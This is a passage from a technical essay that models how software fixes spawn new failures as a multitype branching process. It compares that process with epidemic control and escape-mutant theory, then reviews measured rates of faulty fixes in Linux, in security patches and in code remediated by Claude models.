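Developers can only log the failures they find. Suppose they record the visible ones and trace each back to the nearest visible failure among its ancestors, skipping any hidden ones in between. The average number of visible failures that they trace to each visible failure is

T = M_vv + M_vh(1 − M_hh)⁻¹M_hv

where v stands for visible and h for hidden. The first term counts the visible failures that a fix causes directly. A fix also causes M_vh hidden failures, which lead to M_vhM_hh more hidden failures, then M_vhM_hh², and so on. These add up to M_vh/(1 − M_hh), and each leads to M_hv visible ones.

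Epidemiologists call T the *type reproduction number*. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003) introduced it for infections with several kinds of host in *A new method for estimating the effort required to control an infectious disease*. The usual measure, the *basic reproduction number* R₀, is the average number of people infected by one case when everyone is susceptible. With several kinds of host, it is the spectral radius of a matrix like M. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* derives T by the same sum over chains. An infected cow infects some cattle directly. It also infects badgers, which infect other badgers, and all these badgers can infect more cattle.

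In the example, T is 0.5 at d = 0, about 0.79 at d = 0.5 and 1.5 at d = 1. If M_hh is below 1, T is on the same side of 1 as ρ, but usually further from 1 because one step of T can span several generations. Roberts (2007), in *The pluses and minuses of R0*, gives malaria as a simple case. The parasite passes from a human to a mosquito and then to another human, which is two generations for R₀ but one step for T, so T equals R₀².

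If fixes have independent results, the visible failures form a one-type branching process with mean T, so the one-type formulas apply. At d = 0.5, one visible failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.7, visible failures, including itself. Developers who count only the direct offspring of visible fixes would measure a mean of 0.5 instead of 0.79 and predict a total of 2. They would also have trouble explaining the extra failures, which have no visible parent.

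T gives little information about the residual stock. At d = 0, T equals M_vv, so a system whose fixes cause no hidden failures has the same record of visible failures as one whose fixes each cause ten. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as how much independent reviewers' findings overlap.

The formula works only if M_hh is below 1 or, with several hidden types, if their own block of M has a spectral radius below 1. Otherwise the sum over hidden chains is infinite. *Structure of epidemic models* gives the same two-type formula and explains that a group with a value above 1 can sustain the infection by itself, so no measure restricted to the other group can control it. In repair, this would happen if fixing hidden failures caused more than one new hidden failure for each one in the system. Repair might then never end, even if every visible failure were fixed perfectly.

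When the condition holds, T gives the effort needed to end the process by acting on one type alone. Suppose that better reviews make a share c of visible fixes completely clean, with no offspring of any type. Then T becomes (1 − c)T, which is below 1 if

c > 1 − 1/T

At d = 1, T is 1.5, so developers need clean fixes for more than a third of the visible failures. Using ρ instead of T in this formula would give a target of about 16%, but ρ would still be 1.10 at that level. Roberts demonstrates the same error with a sexually transmitted infection in which health workers protect only a high-risk group. The number of people in that group who need protection follows directly from the group's T, but not from R₀, which averages over all the groups.

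The formula also works for hidden failures, with the two types swapped. In the example, their type reproduction number is 0.6d + 0.8d = dk, which equals k when developers find every hidden failure (d = 1). At k = 1.4, the target is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. For the number of failures to shrink, developers who find every hidden failure would have to either fix more than 29% of them cleanly or leave more than 29% unfixed.

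### Epidemic control through visible cases

Public health officials can isolate people with symptoms, but some of those people have already infected others, and some infected people never develop symptoms. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolation is enough. They used R₀ and a second quantity, θ, the share of all transmission that occurs before symptoms or without any.

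If isolation begins as soon as symptoms appear and prevents a share ε of the later transmission, it reduces the reproduction number to

R₀(1 − ε + εθ)

Perfect isolation (ε = 1) lowers the reproduction number to R₀θ, the number of people each patient infects while showing no symptoms. It controls the outbreak only if this number is below 1, which requires θ to be below 1/R₀. If R₀ = 3 and θ = 0.1, isolation that is 90% effective lowers the reproduction number to 0.57. If θ is 0.4 instead, even perfect isolation leaves it at 1.2.

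Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four viruses from published data and used their model to predict how well isolation and contact tracing would work. Contact tracing means finding and quarantining the people a known patient may have infected.

| Virus | R₀ | θ | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Isolation may fail alone but works with contact tracing |
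| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | Both would have done little early in the pandemic |

HIV may spread less readily than smallpox, but by this analysis it is much harder to control with these measures, because nearly all its transmission happens before anyone notices symptoms. The values of θ are rough. For SARS, the team estimated infectiousness from viral levels in patients and chose a distribution that would make θ as large as possible, so 11% is an upper estimate. The ranges also assume that isolation starts without delay. In Hong Kong, patients often waited two days or more before entering hospital, and infections they caused in that time count toward θ. A delay in isolation therefore shifts the threshold, unlike a delay in fixing a failure, because a patient keeps infecting people in the meantime.

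Inaba and Nishiura (2008), in *The type-reproduction number, the serial interval and the intrinsic growth rate*, connected this result with T. If a person infects R₁ others before symptoms and R₂ afterwards, the type reproduction number of visible cases is R₂/(1 − R₁), provided R₁ is below 1. For a disease in which R₁ and R₂ total 3, the control target 1 − 1/T requires isolation to be 74% effective at θ = 0.1 and 95% effective at θ = 0.3. At θ = 0.4, R₁ is 1.2, so the formula no longer applies and even perfect isolation is not enough.

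Hidden generations also lengthen the time between visible ones. Suppose R₁ is 0.5, and symptoms take four days on average to appear and last five days. The average interval between the onset of symptoms in a patient and in the people they infect directly is nine days. When the interval also includes chains of people without symptoms, Inaba and Nishiura's formula gives 4/(1 − 0.5) + 5 = 13 days. They show that when growth is slow, T is approximately 1 plus this longer interval times the growth rate. If cases grow by 2% a day, T is about 1.26, while the nine-day interval would give only 1.18. Developers who estimate T from the growth of visible failures would also underestimate it if they used only the interval for direct offspring.

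The main prediction has held up well. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, note that health authorities contained the SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 after about 800 deaths, while the virus that causes Covid-19 continues to circulate. They name transmission by people without symptoms as a key reason for the difference. They also point out that "under control" can mean at least three things: that transmission in an area has stopped, that the reproduction number is below 1, or that the number of severe cases stays below some limit. Someone who reports that software repairs are under control could likewise mean either that ρ is below 1 or that few dangerous failures remain. The example with four types met the first standard while its number of catastrophic hidden failures grew.

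Reducing visible cases makes hidden cases a larger share of those that remain. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* reports that hospitals isolated patients with symptoms more effectively as the first outbreak went on. This probably lowered the reproduction number and raised the share of infections from people with few symptoms. For instance, if R₀ is 2 and θ is 0.3, isolation that is 80% effective lowers the reproduction number to 0.88 and raises that share from 30% to 68%. Similarly, when developers improve their fixes of visible failures, fixes of hidden failures will account for a larger share of new failures, even though nothing has got worse.

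A person without symptoms can spread a disease, but a hidden failure in the model has no offspring until somebody finds and fixes it. Testing people without symptoms therefore helps to control an epidemic because isolation prevents infections, while software tests that reveal hidden failures lead to more fixes, which reduce the number of failures only if they introduce few enough new ones. The comparison with epidemics is closer when failures spread without repair, for example when programmers copy faulty code into other programs. The model would then need extra entries in M that do not depend on d.

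Contact tracing can find some hidden cases. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* places it between measures for known cases, which use resources efficiently but often fail, and measures for the whole population, which usually work but cost a lot. Tracing succeeded against smallpox and SARS but not against foot-and-mouth disease in Britain. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, it reduced transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective, but made little difference when θ was very high. Their simpler equations had overestimated its benefit when isolation was imperfect because they treated isolation and tracing as independent. In practice, tracing can start only from patients whom officials have already found.

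A developer can do something similar by re-examining everything a fix changed as soon as one new failure turns up. How much this reveals depends on whether the same fixes tend to cause both visible and hidden failures. Suppose each fix causes a visible failure with probability 0.5 and a hidden one with probability 0.4. If every fix that causes a hidden failure also causes a visible one, the visible failures lead the developer to all the fixes with hidden failures. If the two kinds of failure occur independently, M is the same, but the visible failures lead to only half of those fixes.

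## The chance of a catastrophic failure before repair ends

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that repair ends, but a catastrophic failure may happen first. Suppose each fix of a minor failure causes on average 0.8 minor and 0.01 catastrophic failures, and that nobody can repair a catastrophic failure, so its row of the offspring matrix contains only zeros.

| M (illustrative) | New minor | New catastrophic |
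|---|---|---|
| Minor failure | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophic failure | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0, so ρ is 0.8 and repair is certain to end. Because no path leads from a catastrophic failure back to a minor one, the eigenvalues don't depend on the 0.01. ρ would still be 0.8 if fixes never caused a catastrophic failure, or if half of them did.

### Expected totals and expected harm

The calculation of the residual stock used the expected totals of each type over all generations, including the starting backlog Z₀. For ρ below 1 these are

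N = Z₀(I − M)⁻¹

The entry of (I − M)⁻¹ in row i, column j is the expected number of type-j failures in a chain that starts from one type-i failure, counting the original. In the example, a chain that starts from one minor failure contains an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minor failures and 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 catastrophic ones. For a backlog of 100 minor failures, the average totals are 500 minor failures and 5 catastrophic ones.

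The earlier illustrative table with four types started from a backlog of 164 failures, 14 of them catastrophic. The expected totals are 148.6 minor visible, 69.8 minor hidden, 9.4 catastrophic visible and 12.5 catastrophic hidden failures. So repair adds about 7.9 catastrophic failures on average, including those that unsuccessful fixes leave in place.

To turn totals into harm, we give each type a *severity weight*, the harm that one failure of that type does, in any common unit. With the weights in a column w,

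expected harm = Z₀(I − M)⁻¹w

If a minor failure has weight 1 and a catastrophic one has weight W, the expected harm from each initial minor failure in the two-type example is 5 + 0.05W. Minor and catastrophic failures contribute equally at W = 100, but at W = 10,000 catastrophic failures account for 500 of the 505 units.

This sum counts five catastrophes as five times as bad as one, which makes little sense if the first one bankrupts the company. An expected total of 5 could also mean about five catastrophes in every project, or 500 in one project out of a hundred and none in the rest. When even one catastrophe is too many, the probability of at least one is more useful than the expected total.

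### The probability that no catastrophic failure appears

In the generating function for fixes of minor failures, f₁(s₁, s₂), every outcome has a factor of s₂ for each catastrophic offspring. Setting s₂ to 0 removes all outcomes with a catastrophic failure and leaves the others unchanged. Let v be the probability that a chain starting from one minor failure never includes a catastrophic one. For this to happen, the first fix must cause no catastrophic failure, and neither must the chains that start from its minor offspring. So

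v = f₁(v, 0)

With several minor types there is one such equation for each, and the answer is the smallest non-negative solution.

Alexander (2013), in *Conditional distributions and waiting times in multitype branching processes*, derives these equations for any type whose first appearance matters, such as a drug-resistant strain. Her method starts with v = 1 and applies the function repeatedly. The nth result is the probability that the type has not appeared by generation n, and the limit is the probability that it never appears. Starting from 0 instead leads to the smallest solution, the probability that the chain ends without the type appearing. The two limits are equal whenever repair is certain to end. They can differ if some minor failures can multiply forever without leading to a catastrophe.

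If the numbers of minor and catastrophic offspring in the example are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the equation becomes

v = exp(−0.8(1 − v) − 0.01)

The solutions are about 0.955 and 1.60, and only the first can be a probability. One minor failure therefore has about a 4.5% chance of leading to a catastrophic failure.

The chains started by different failures are independent, so the probability that a backlog leads to no catastrophic failure is the product of the probabilities for each failure in it. Probabilists call this the *branching property*, and *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) uses it to calculate whether a mutant will invade a population. With 100 minor failures at the start, the probability of no catastrophic failure is v¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 99%, even though repairs are certain to end.

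Alexander's repeated calculation also shows when the first catastrophic failure is likely to appear.

| Generation (illustrative) | Expected minor failures | Chance that a catastrophic failure has appeared | If none has appeared, chance that one still will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 99% |
| 1 | 80 | 63% | 97% |
| 2 | 64 | 83% | 94% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 96% | 72% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 98.6% | 29% |

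Most of the danger comes early, when the team has the most fixes to make. But a team that has cut its backlog by two thirds in five generations, without a catastrophic failure, still has a 72% chance of one before it finishes.

Teams that avoid a catastrophic failure also have misleadingly good records. In their chains, the number of minor offspring per fix still follows a Poisson distribution, but its mean is 0.8v, or about 0.76, so the chains average 4.2 minor failures instead of 5. Because these records contain no catastrophic failures, a modeller who fills in M from surviving projects would enter a zero where the true value is 0.01. Alexander warns that estimates can be skewed in this way when they depend on what is already known to have happened.

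The chance of at least one catastrophic failure depends on the whole offspring distribution, whereas the expected number depends only on the averages. Suppose that one fix in a thousand causes ten catastrophic failures and the others cause none. The mean is still 0.01 per fix, and a backlog of 100 still leads to 5 expected catastrophic failures, but the chance of at least one is only 39%. Clustering among the minor failures has a weaker effect. If a fix causes eight minor failures with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, the chance of a catastrophic failure is 3.4% instead of 4.5% starting from one initial failure, and 97% starting from 100. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, note that Poisson distributions usually fit epidemic data poorly, and they may fit repair data no better. Whatever the distribution, the chance of at least one catastrophic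 failure can never exceed the expected number.

### How the chance depends on the two rates

Let m be the mean number of minor failures per fix, c the mean number of catastrophic failures per fix, and x = 1 − v the chance that a chain from one minor failure includes a catastrophic failure. Each cell in the next table gives x, followed by the corresponding chance for a backlog of 100.

| m (illustrative) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 | c = 0.0001 |
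|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0%; 86% | 0.20%; 18% | 0.02%; 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 4.5%; 99% | 0.49%; 39% | 0.05%; 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.2%; over 99.9% | 0.95%; 62% | 0.10%; 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 12.6%; over 99.9% | 3.5%; 97% | 0.73%; 52% |
| 1 | 13.5%; over 99.9% | 4.4%; 99% | 1.4%; 76% |

Taking logarithms of the equation for v and keeping the first two terms in x explains the pattern:

(1 − m)x + x²/2 ≈ c

If m is well below 1 and c is small, the squared term is negligible and x is about c/(1 − m), the expected number of catastrophic failures. Cutting c to a tenth then cuts the chance to about a tenth. At m = 1 the first term vanishes and x is about √(2c), so cutting c to a hundredth cuts the chance only to about a tenth. *Skeletons of near-critical Bienaymé-Galton-Watson branching processes* (2013) shows that near m = 1 the time to the first dangerous mutation grows in proportion to one over the square root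 of the mutation rate. At m = 1, cutting c to a hundredth would therefore make a catastrophic failure, if one comes at all, typically take about ten times as many generations to appear.

Epidemiologists have found the same dependence on m. A virus that has just crossed from animals to humans may spread too poorly to cause an epidemic, but every new infection gives it another opportunity to mutate. According to *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, raising the virus's reproduction number can substantially raise the chance that it evolves into an epidemic strain, even if the number stays below 1. In *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, Breban and Schneider (2024) approximate this chance by an expression of the form c/(1 − m) times the chance that a mutant strain starts an epidemic. They conclude that the original strain's reproduction number matters more than the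 mutation rate.

For repair, this is true only when m is fairly large. At m = 0.8, a 10% cut in m lowers the expected number of catastrophic failures by 29%, while a 10% cut in c lowers it by 10%. Below m = 0.5, a small percentage cut in c is more effective than the same cut in m. Even if fixes caused no minor failures, the 100 fixes of the original backlog would still have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure at c = 0.01.

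### From a catastrophic failure to a catastrophe

The calculation so far treats every catastrophic failure as a disaster from the moment it exists, but a defect may do no harm for years, or ever. Debian's guessable keys, for instance, had led to no reported attack when the project announced the problem. A *catastrophe* occurs only if something triggers the failure before people remove it or retire the system.

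Let t be the probability of this. If catastrophic failures that are never triggered have no offspring, we replace the 0 in the equation for v with 1 − t:

v = f₁(v, 1 − t)

With Poisson offspring, this has the same effect as multiplying c by t. If one catastrophic failure in ten is triggered, c = 0.01 in the table above becomes 0.001. The chance of a catastrophe then falls from 4.5% to 0.49% for one minor failure, and from 99% to 39% for a backlog of 100.

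The people who find a catastrophic failure in time will usually fix it, and that fix can have offspring too. Let f₂ be the generating function for the offspring of a catastrophic failure that is not triggered, and w₂ the probability that a chain starting from a catastrophic failure leads to no catastrophe. Then

v = f₁(v, w₂)

w₂ = (1 − t) f₂(v, w₂)

Suppose maintainers find and fix all the untriggered catastrophic failures, and each fix causes an average of two minor failures, again with a Poisson distribution, and no catastrophic ones. At t = 0.1, the chance of a catastrophe rises only slightly, from 0.49% to 0.54% for one minor failure and from 39% to 42% for a backlog of 100. The same equations cover backlogs that already contain catastrophic failures. Each of these multiplies the probability of no catastrophe by w₂, which is 0.89 in this example, so ten of them alone would reduce it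 by more than two thirds.

The value of t depends on a race between discovery and harm. If people find a failure at a constant rate b and something triggers it at a constant rate a,

t = a/(a + b)

Suppose a catastrophic failure would be triggered after 200 months on average. Then t is about 0.25% for a visible failure that maintainers find in half a month on average, and 20%, or 80 times as high, for a hidden one that takes them 50 months on average. Slow discovery did not affect whether repair ends, but it accounts for most of the risk here. If half of the new catastrophic failures in the example were visible and half hidden, nearly 99% of the catastrophes would come from the hidden half.

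Constant rates are a simplification, especially where attackers are involved. Publicity about a vulnerability, as in the Log4j case, helps maintainers find other defects, but attackers also learn from it what to try, so a and b may rise together.

### Escape mutants

Biologists have studied the same problem for populations that are dying out under treatment. In *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention* (2003), Iwasa, Michor and Nowak asked how likely a population is to produce *escape mutants*, variants that can withstand a drug, vaccine or immune response that would otherwise eradicate the population. Some biologists call this kind of escape "evolutionary rescue". The paper uses a multi-type branching process that allows for any network of possible mutations. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak returned to the subject in *Evolutionary dynamics of invasion and escape* (2004).

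Serra (2006), in *On the waiting time to escape*, worked out the two-type case. Each individual of the original type has an average of m offspring, with m below 1, and each offspring mutates with probability u. If I is the total number of mutants that arise from parents of the original type, its generating function satisfies

f_I(s) = f₁(us + (1 − u)f_I(s))

where f₁ is now the generating function for all the offspring of one original-type individual. At s = 0 this gives the probability that no mutant ever arises. If the number of offspring is Poisson with mean 0.81 and one offspring in 81 mutates, each individual has an average of 0.8 offspring of its own type and 0.01 mutants. The equation at s = 0 is then exactly the one for v, and the chance of a mutant is the same 4.5%. Serra also found the expected number of new mutants in generation k, which is um[m(1 − u)]ᵏ⁻¹. With these figures it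 is 0.01 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹, which adds up to 0.05 over all generations.

A mutant's line may die out by chance, with probability q₀, just as a catastrophic failure may never be triggered. Setting s to q₀ instead of 0 gives the probability that no mutant establishes a lasting population, so 1 − q₀ corresponds to t. If the number of offspring per mutant follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, q₀ is about 0.20 and the chance of escape is 3.6%. Breban and Schneider model infections in continuous time and get q₀ = 1/2 for the same mean, which would lower the chance of escape to 2.4%.

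In general, these equations have no simple solution. Serra credits Iwasa and colleagues with approximations for small mutation rates. *Dynamics of escape mutants* (Serra and Haccou, 2007) derives others for the probability of escape, the waiting time and the time until mutants become numerous. Alexander notes that such approximations can be far off when the rates are not small enough. In the repair example, c/(1 − m) gives 5% instead of 4.5% at m = 0.8, but 100% instead of 12.6% at m = 0.99.

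Escape models also show how much protection an extra step provides. Reporting on research into targeted cancer drugs, The New York Times (2013) quotes Martin Nowak, one of the pioneers of escape models, as saying that giving two drugs one after the other is "a certain recipe for treatment failure". His colleagues proposed giving two drugs at once, so that a cell would have to resist both to survive. The equivalent in repair is a system in which a catastrophe requires two mistakes in succession. Suppose that fixing an ordinary minor failure causes, on average, 0.8 more of the same kind and 0.01 failures that weaken a safeguard. Suppose also that only fixes of weakened safeguards can cause catastrophic failures, and that each such fix causes, on average, 0.8 more weakened safeguards and 0.01 catastrophic failures. The chance of a catastrophic failure from 100 ordinary minor failures is then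 20%, compared with 99% if fixes of ordinary minor failures caused the 0.01 catastrophic failures directly.

New failures may keep arriving from outside, as animal viruses keep infecting people. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates a series of introductions, each of which ends with either the pathogen's extinction or the emergence of an adapted strain. Similarly, a software company may add ten minor failures with every release. In the example with m = 0.8 and c = 0.01, its team finishes the repairs after each release with probability 1, but each release has a 37% chance of leading to a catastrophic failure. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure is 99%, the same as for 100 minor failures at once.

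The analogy between mutants and catastrophic failures fails in several ways. Unlike an escape mutant, which is dangerous because it multiplies, a catastrophic failure can do its damage without causing further failures. Repair also has no counterpart to harmful mutations. Loverdo and Lloyd-Smith (2013) point out in *Evolutionary Invasion and Escape in the Presence of Deleterious Mutations* that most mutations harm the organism that carries them, so a higher mutation rate can make a lineage less likely to survive. Careless fixes don't have this benefit, because a new failure does not remove the existing ones.

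Unlike viruses and cancer cells, which reproduce with or without treatment, failures in the model have offspring only when someone makes a fix. The maintainers in the example could therefore avoid every new catastrophic failure by leaving all 100 minor failures unfixed. That might be sensible for misspelt labels in a power station's control software, but not for failures that keep causing harm until they are fixed.

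Evidence is easier to obtain in biology, at least in the laboratory. Luria and Delbrück combined a mathematical model with experiments on bacteria that become resistant to viruses. *Competing evolutionary paths in growing populations with applications to multidrug resistance* explains that researchers can infer the mutation rate from p₀, the probability of finding no resistant cells at a given time. To use this method on repairs, researchers would need many comparable systems with the same initial failures and equally careful maintainers. Outside the laboratory, epidemiologists have much the same difficulty as maintainers. Breban and Schneider note that researchers have estimated how well the first SARS virus spread before and after it adapted to humans, but not how often the necessary mutations occur. Catastrophic failures are also rare, so records of repairs may put only an upper limit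 on c.

### Are severity weights arbitrary?

Critics of severity weights can argue that no fact determines whether a catastrophe is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a minor failure, and that the choice can decide the result. Suppose that each fix by one team causes an average of 0.8 minor and 0.01 catastrophic failures, while each fix by another team causes 0.5 and 0.03. If a catastrophe is W times as bad as a minor failure, the expected harm for each initial minor failure is 5 + 0.05W for the first team and 2 + 0.06W for the second. The second team does less harm than the first if W is below 300 and more if W is above 300, so a manager who already prefers one team could choose W to favor that team.

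The probability of a catastrophic failure can be calculated without weights. Assuming Poisson distributions, it is 4.5% per initial failure for the first team and 5.7% for the second, so the first team is safer however bad a catastrophe would be. This answers the objection for anyone whose only aim is to avoid a catastrophe, even when the harm is too great for any finite weight.

The calculation still requires a decision about which failures count as catastrophic, and people may revise that decision, as Apache revised its severity score for the flaw left by the incomplete Log4j patch. If a broader definition doubles the first team's c to 0.02, its chance of a catastrophic failure rises from 4.5% to 8.2%, even though its work hasn't changed. Deciding which failures are catastrophic is still easier than assigning a number to every type, and a team can repeat the calculation with different definitions.

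Weights are also needed when avoiding a catastrophe means accepting more minor failures. The second team leaves its users with fewer than half as many minor failures as the first, so a manager who hires the first team accepts the extra ones in exchange for a risk of catastrophe that is 1.2 percentage points lower per initial failure. Judging this trade worthwhile implies some limit on how many minor failures are worth accepting to avoid one catastrophe. The manager can see the probability of catastrophe before making that judgement, whereas a single figure for expected harm already depends on it.

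## Measured rates of new failures from software fixes

Researchers have measured how often real fixes go wrong, first for fixes by programmers and more recently for fixes by AI models. Their results can replace some of the invented numbers in the offspring matrix, but the units differ. Some researchers count fixes that went wrong, some count new failures per fix, and some count failing tests. The matrix also separates r, the chance that the old failure survives its fix, from a, the mean number of new failures, while most researchers combine the two.

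Another measure is the share of all bugs that come from fixes. In the bug databases of Ant, AspectJ and Rhino, three open-source Java projects, bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs. In the one-type model, if maintainers fix every failure, N failures lead to N fixes, which produce mN offspring on average, so this share is m. The Java figure therefore corresponds to an m of at most 0.09, provided that maintainers fixed all the bugs and recognised every one that came from a fix.

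### Operating systems

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Almost half of the mistakes were serious: they could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. These figures imply that roughly 7 to 12 fixes in every 100 led to serious problems. Many of these would still count as minor in the model, since users can usually restart a crashed computer.

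An incorrect fix can leave more than one failure, so the share of incorrect fixes may be lower than the mean number of offspring. That mean would reach 1 only if incorrect fixes left an average of 4.1 failures each at the highest of these rates, or 6.8 at the lowest.

Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at once and interfere with each other, 39% were incorrect. That is four to six times the rate for memory bugs, such as writing past the end of an array, so the memory rate is about 7% to 10%. A fix for one concurrency bug can easily cause another. For example, a programmer may add locks to stop two threads from changing the same data, and the threads may then wait forever for each other's locks. If every incorrect fix left exactly one concurrency bug, concurrency bugs would have an average of 0.39 offspring of the same kind per fix, and an average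 chain would contain 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6, bugs.

A concurrency bug and a memory bug can both visibly crash a computer, but their fixes have very different results. A modeller may therefore have to split a class of failures with the same severity and detectability by the cause of the bug, as with the misspelt labels and the timing errors.

The results also depend on who makes the fix. Yin and colleagues found that developers and reviewers of incorrect fixes often knew too little about the code, and that 27% of these fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. Calculating how much riskier a newcomer's fix is would also require the newcomers' share of correct fixes.

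### Regressions in Linux

Xiao and colleagues, who reconstructed the chain of graphics-driver bugs, collected 1,579 Linux regressions and 1,542 commits that fixed them. Sixty of these fixes (3.9%) introduced another regression, a rate far below the range that Yin and colleagues found.

The true rate must be higher, for several reasons. A new failure counted only if both it and the old bug were recorded as regressions in the kernel's bug tracker, so unreported failures were left out. A fix that did not work did not count as introducing a bug. Xiao and colleagues also could not trace every regression to its origin. If a bug report did not name the commit that caused the bug, they looked for the commit that had written the lines the fix changed. This method fails when a fix only adds lines, and they used it only for fixes within a single file.

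As a result, both the introducing and the fixing commits were known for 1,128 of the 1,907 regressions in the versions considered. If the untraced regressions came from fixes as often as the traced ones did, the rate would rise to at most about 6.6%. This correction still leaves out unreported regressions.

The 60 fixes produced 100 chains, with lengths from 3 to 6. These lengths count the links between bugs and commits, so a chain of length 3 or 4 contains two bugs, and a chain of length 6 contains three. Only five chains had three bugs, so after one fix had introduced a regression, the next fix introduced another in about 5% of cases, close to the 3.9% for all fixes. This agrees with the model's assumption that offspring rates stay the same across generations, but it is weak evidence because the chains overlap. A single cluster of 14 bugs, all in the code for power management and hardware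 configuration, accounts for 24 of the 100 chains.

Some parent bugs seem riskier than others here too. In 71% of the chains, the first bug was the hardest to fix, and Xiao and colleagues advise developers to take more care with difficult bugs because fixing them is likely to cause new ones. Most of the bugs on chains were in device drivers and other code close to the hardware. Developers cannot test a change on every machine that will run it, so the new bug appears only when someone with an affected machine installs the update. In 13 of the chains, the last bug appeared at least four major versions after the first.

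In one kernel version, a bug on a chain took 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression, and chains accounted for 43.6% of the total time spent fixing regressions.

### Security fixes

If the parent failure is a security flaw, both it and its offspring may be catastrophic. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for Linux security fixes described as incomplete or incorrect. They had found 26 when the work ended in August 2022. Eleven of these fixes removed only part of the original flaw, and the other 15 handled it wrongly or introduced a new one.

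One of the mistakes was a typing error. A developer fixing a data leak from the kernel cleared the wrong field of memory, so data could still leak. The mistake went uncorrected for 1,564 days. Most of the others lasted between 50 and 200 days, and some only a few hours.

Several developers fixed a flaw in one place but overlooked the same flaw elsewhere. In 2016, for example, developers fixed a flaw in several file systems but missed one. How such a case enters the matrix depends on what counts as one failure. If all copies of the flaw count as one failure, the fix was partial and the case counts toward r. If each copy is a separate failure, the missed copy belongs to generation 0, like the older defects in Log4j, and the fix had no offspring.

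Liu and colleagues did not examine a sample of fixes, so their 26 cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They cite earlier research in which 12% of security fixes were incomplete. Linux had more than 2,650 catalogued security flaws when they wrote, so 26 failed fixes would be only about 1%. That figure is probably lower largely because few people label failed fixes as such in a database.

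Wu, who designed a tool called Klaus that tests kernel patches, estimates that about 6% of Linux patches are incorrect. Klaus exposed 30 incorrect patches among several hundred, and developers have confirmed and corrected 25 of them. Three of the resulting bugs were more useful to attackers than the bugs the patches were meant to remove. In these cases the fix made a failure more severe, but three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

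A patch can also activate a previously harmless defect. According to *Fragment Amnesia*, an analysis by the security company Antiy, the patch for Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel vulnerability, made a dormant defect exploitable, which created a vulnerability called Fragnesia. In the model, Fragnesia is an offspring of the patch even though the defect is older, because a failure requires both a defect and an unwanted behaviour, and the behaviour became possible only with the patch.

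Long delays in finding bugs make all the rates for Linux too low. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reports that the average time a kernel bug stays hidden ranges from 1.1 years in the BPF subsystem to 4.2 years in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in vehicles. One security researcher found a way around a 2024 fix a year later. Anyone who follows each fix for only six months will miss many of its offspring, and more in some parts of the kernel than in others.

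### Claude models fixing their own programs

AI models now write many fixes, and researchers can have them repeat a repair many times under identical conditions. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) asked four Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) to write Python programs for 26 tasks in which programmers often make security mistakes. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, checked each program for known patterns of vulnerable code. The model then reviewed and rewrote the program in a separate step to remove the problems, and the scanners checked the result.

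Surikov tried two configurations. In one, the model received only the findings of its own review, with background information about each type of weakness. In the other, it also received the scanners' findings. Each model did all 26 tasks ten times in each configuration, for a total of 1,040 rewritten programs, or *remediations*, per configuration across all models.

| Configuration | Scanner findings per program, before and after | Remediations with a new finding | New findings | New findings per remediation |
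|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own review only | 1.34 and 0.78 | 19.7% | 295 | 0.28 |
| Scanner findings added | 1.34 and 0.58 | 18.2% | 278 | 0.27 |

By model and configuration, the share of remediations with a new finding ranged from 15% to 22%.

Each remediation covers a whole program, and an average program had 1.34 findings, so a rate of 0.28 new findings per remediation is about 0.21 per original finding. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. When each model worked only from its own review, Opus 4.8 introduced fewer new findings per remediation than Haiku 4.5 (0.26 against 0.32) but more per original finding (0.31 against 0.16), because the programs Opus had written started with fewer findings (0.82 each, against 2.03 for Haiku).

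The rate per finding is also flawed, because remediation included programs in which the scanners had found nothing. These were about 42% of all programs and 54% of those that Opus wrote. Rewriting them could add findings but not remove any. It may also have fixed real problems that only the model's review had noticed, which the count of failures fixed omits. The number of offspring per failure is therefore somewhere near these figures, but the data don't determine it.

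Surikov's totals also let us roughly separate r from a. When the model had only its own review, findings per program fell from 1.34 to 0.78. Of those 0.78, 0.28 were new and 0.50 were survivors, about 37% of the original findings. When the model also received the scanners' findings, about 23% survived. Telling the model where the problems were therefore made its fixes succeed more often, but it hardly changed the number of new findings per original finding, which went from 0.21 to 0.20. The separation is rough because Surikov counted a finding as new only if its type was absent before, so a second finding of an existing type would look like a survivor.

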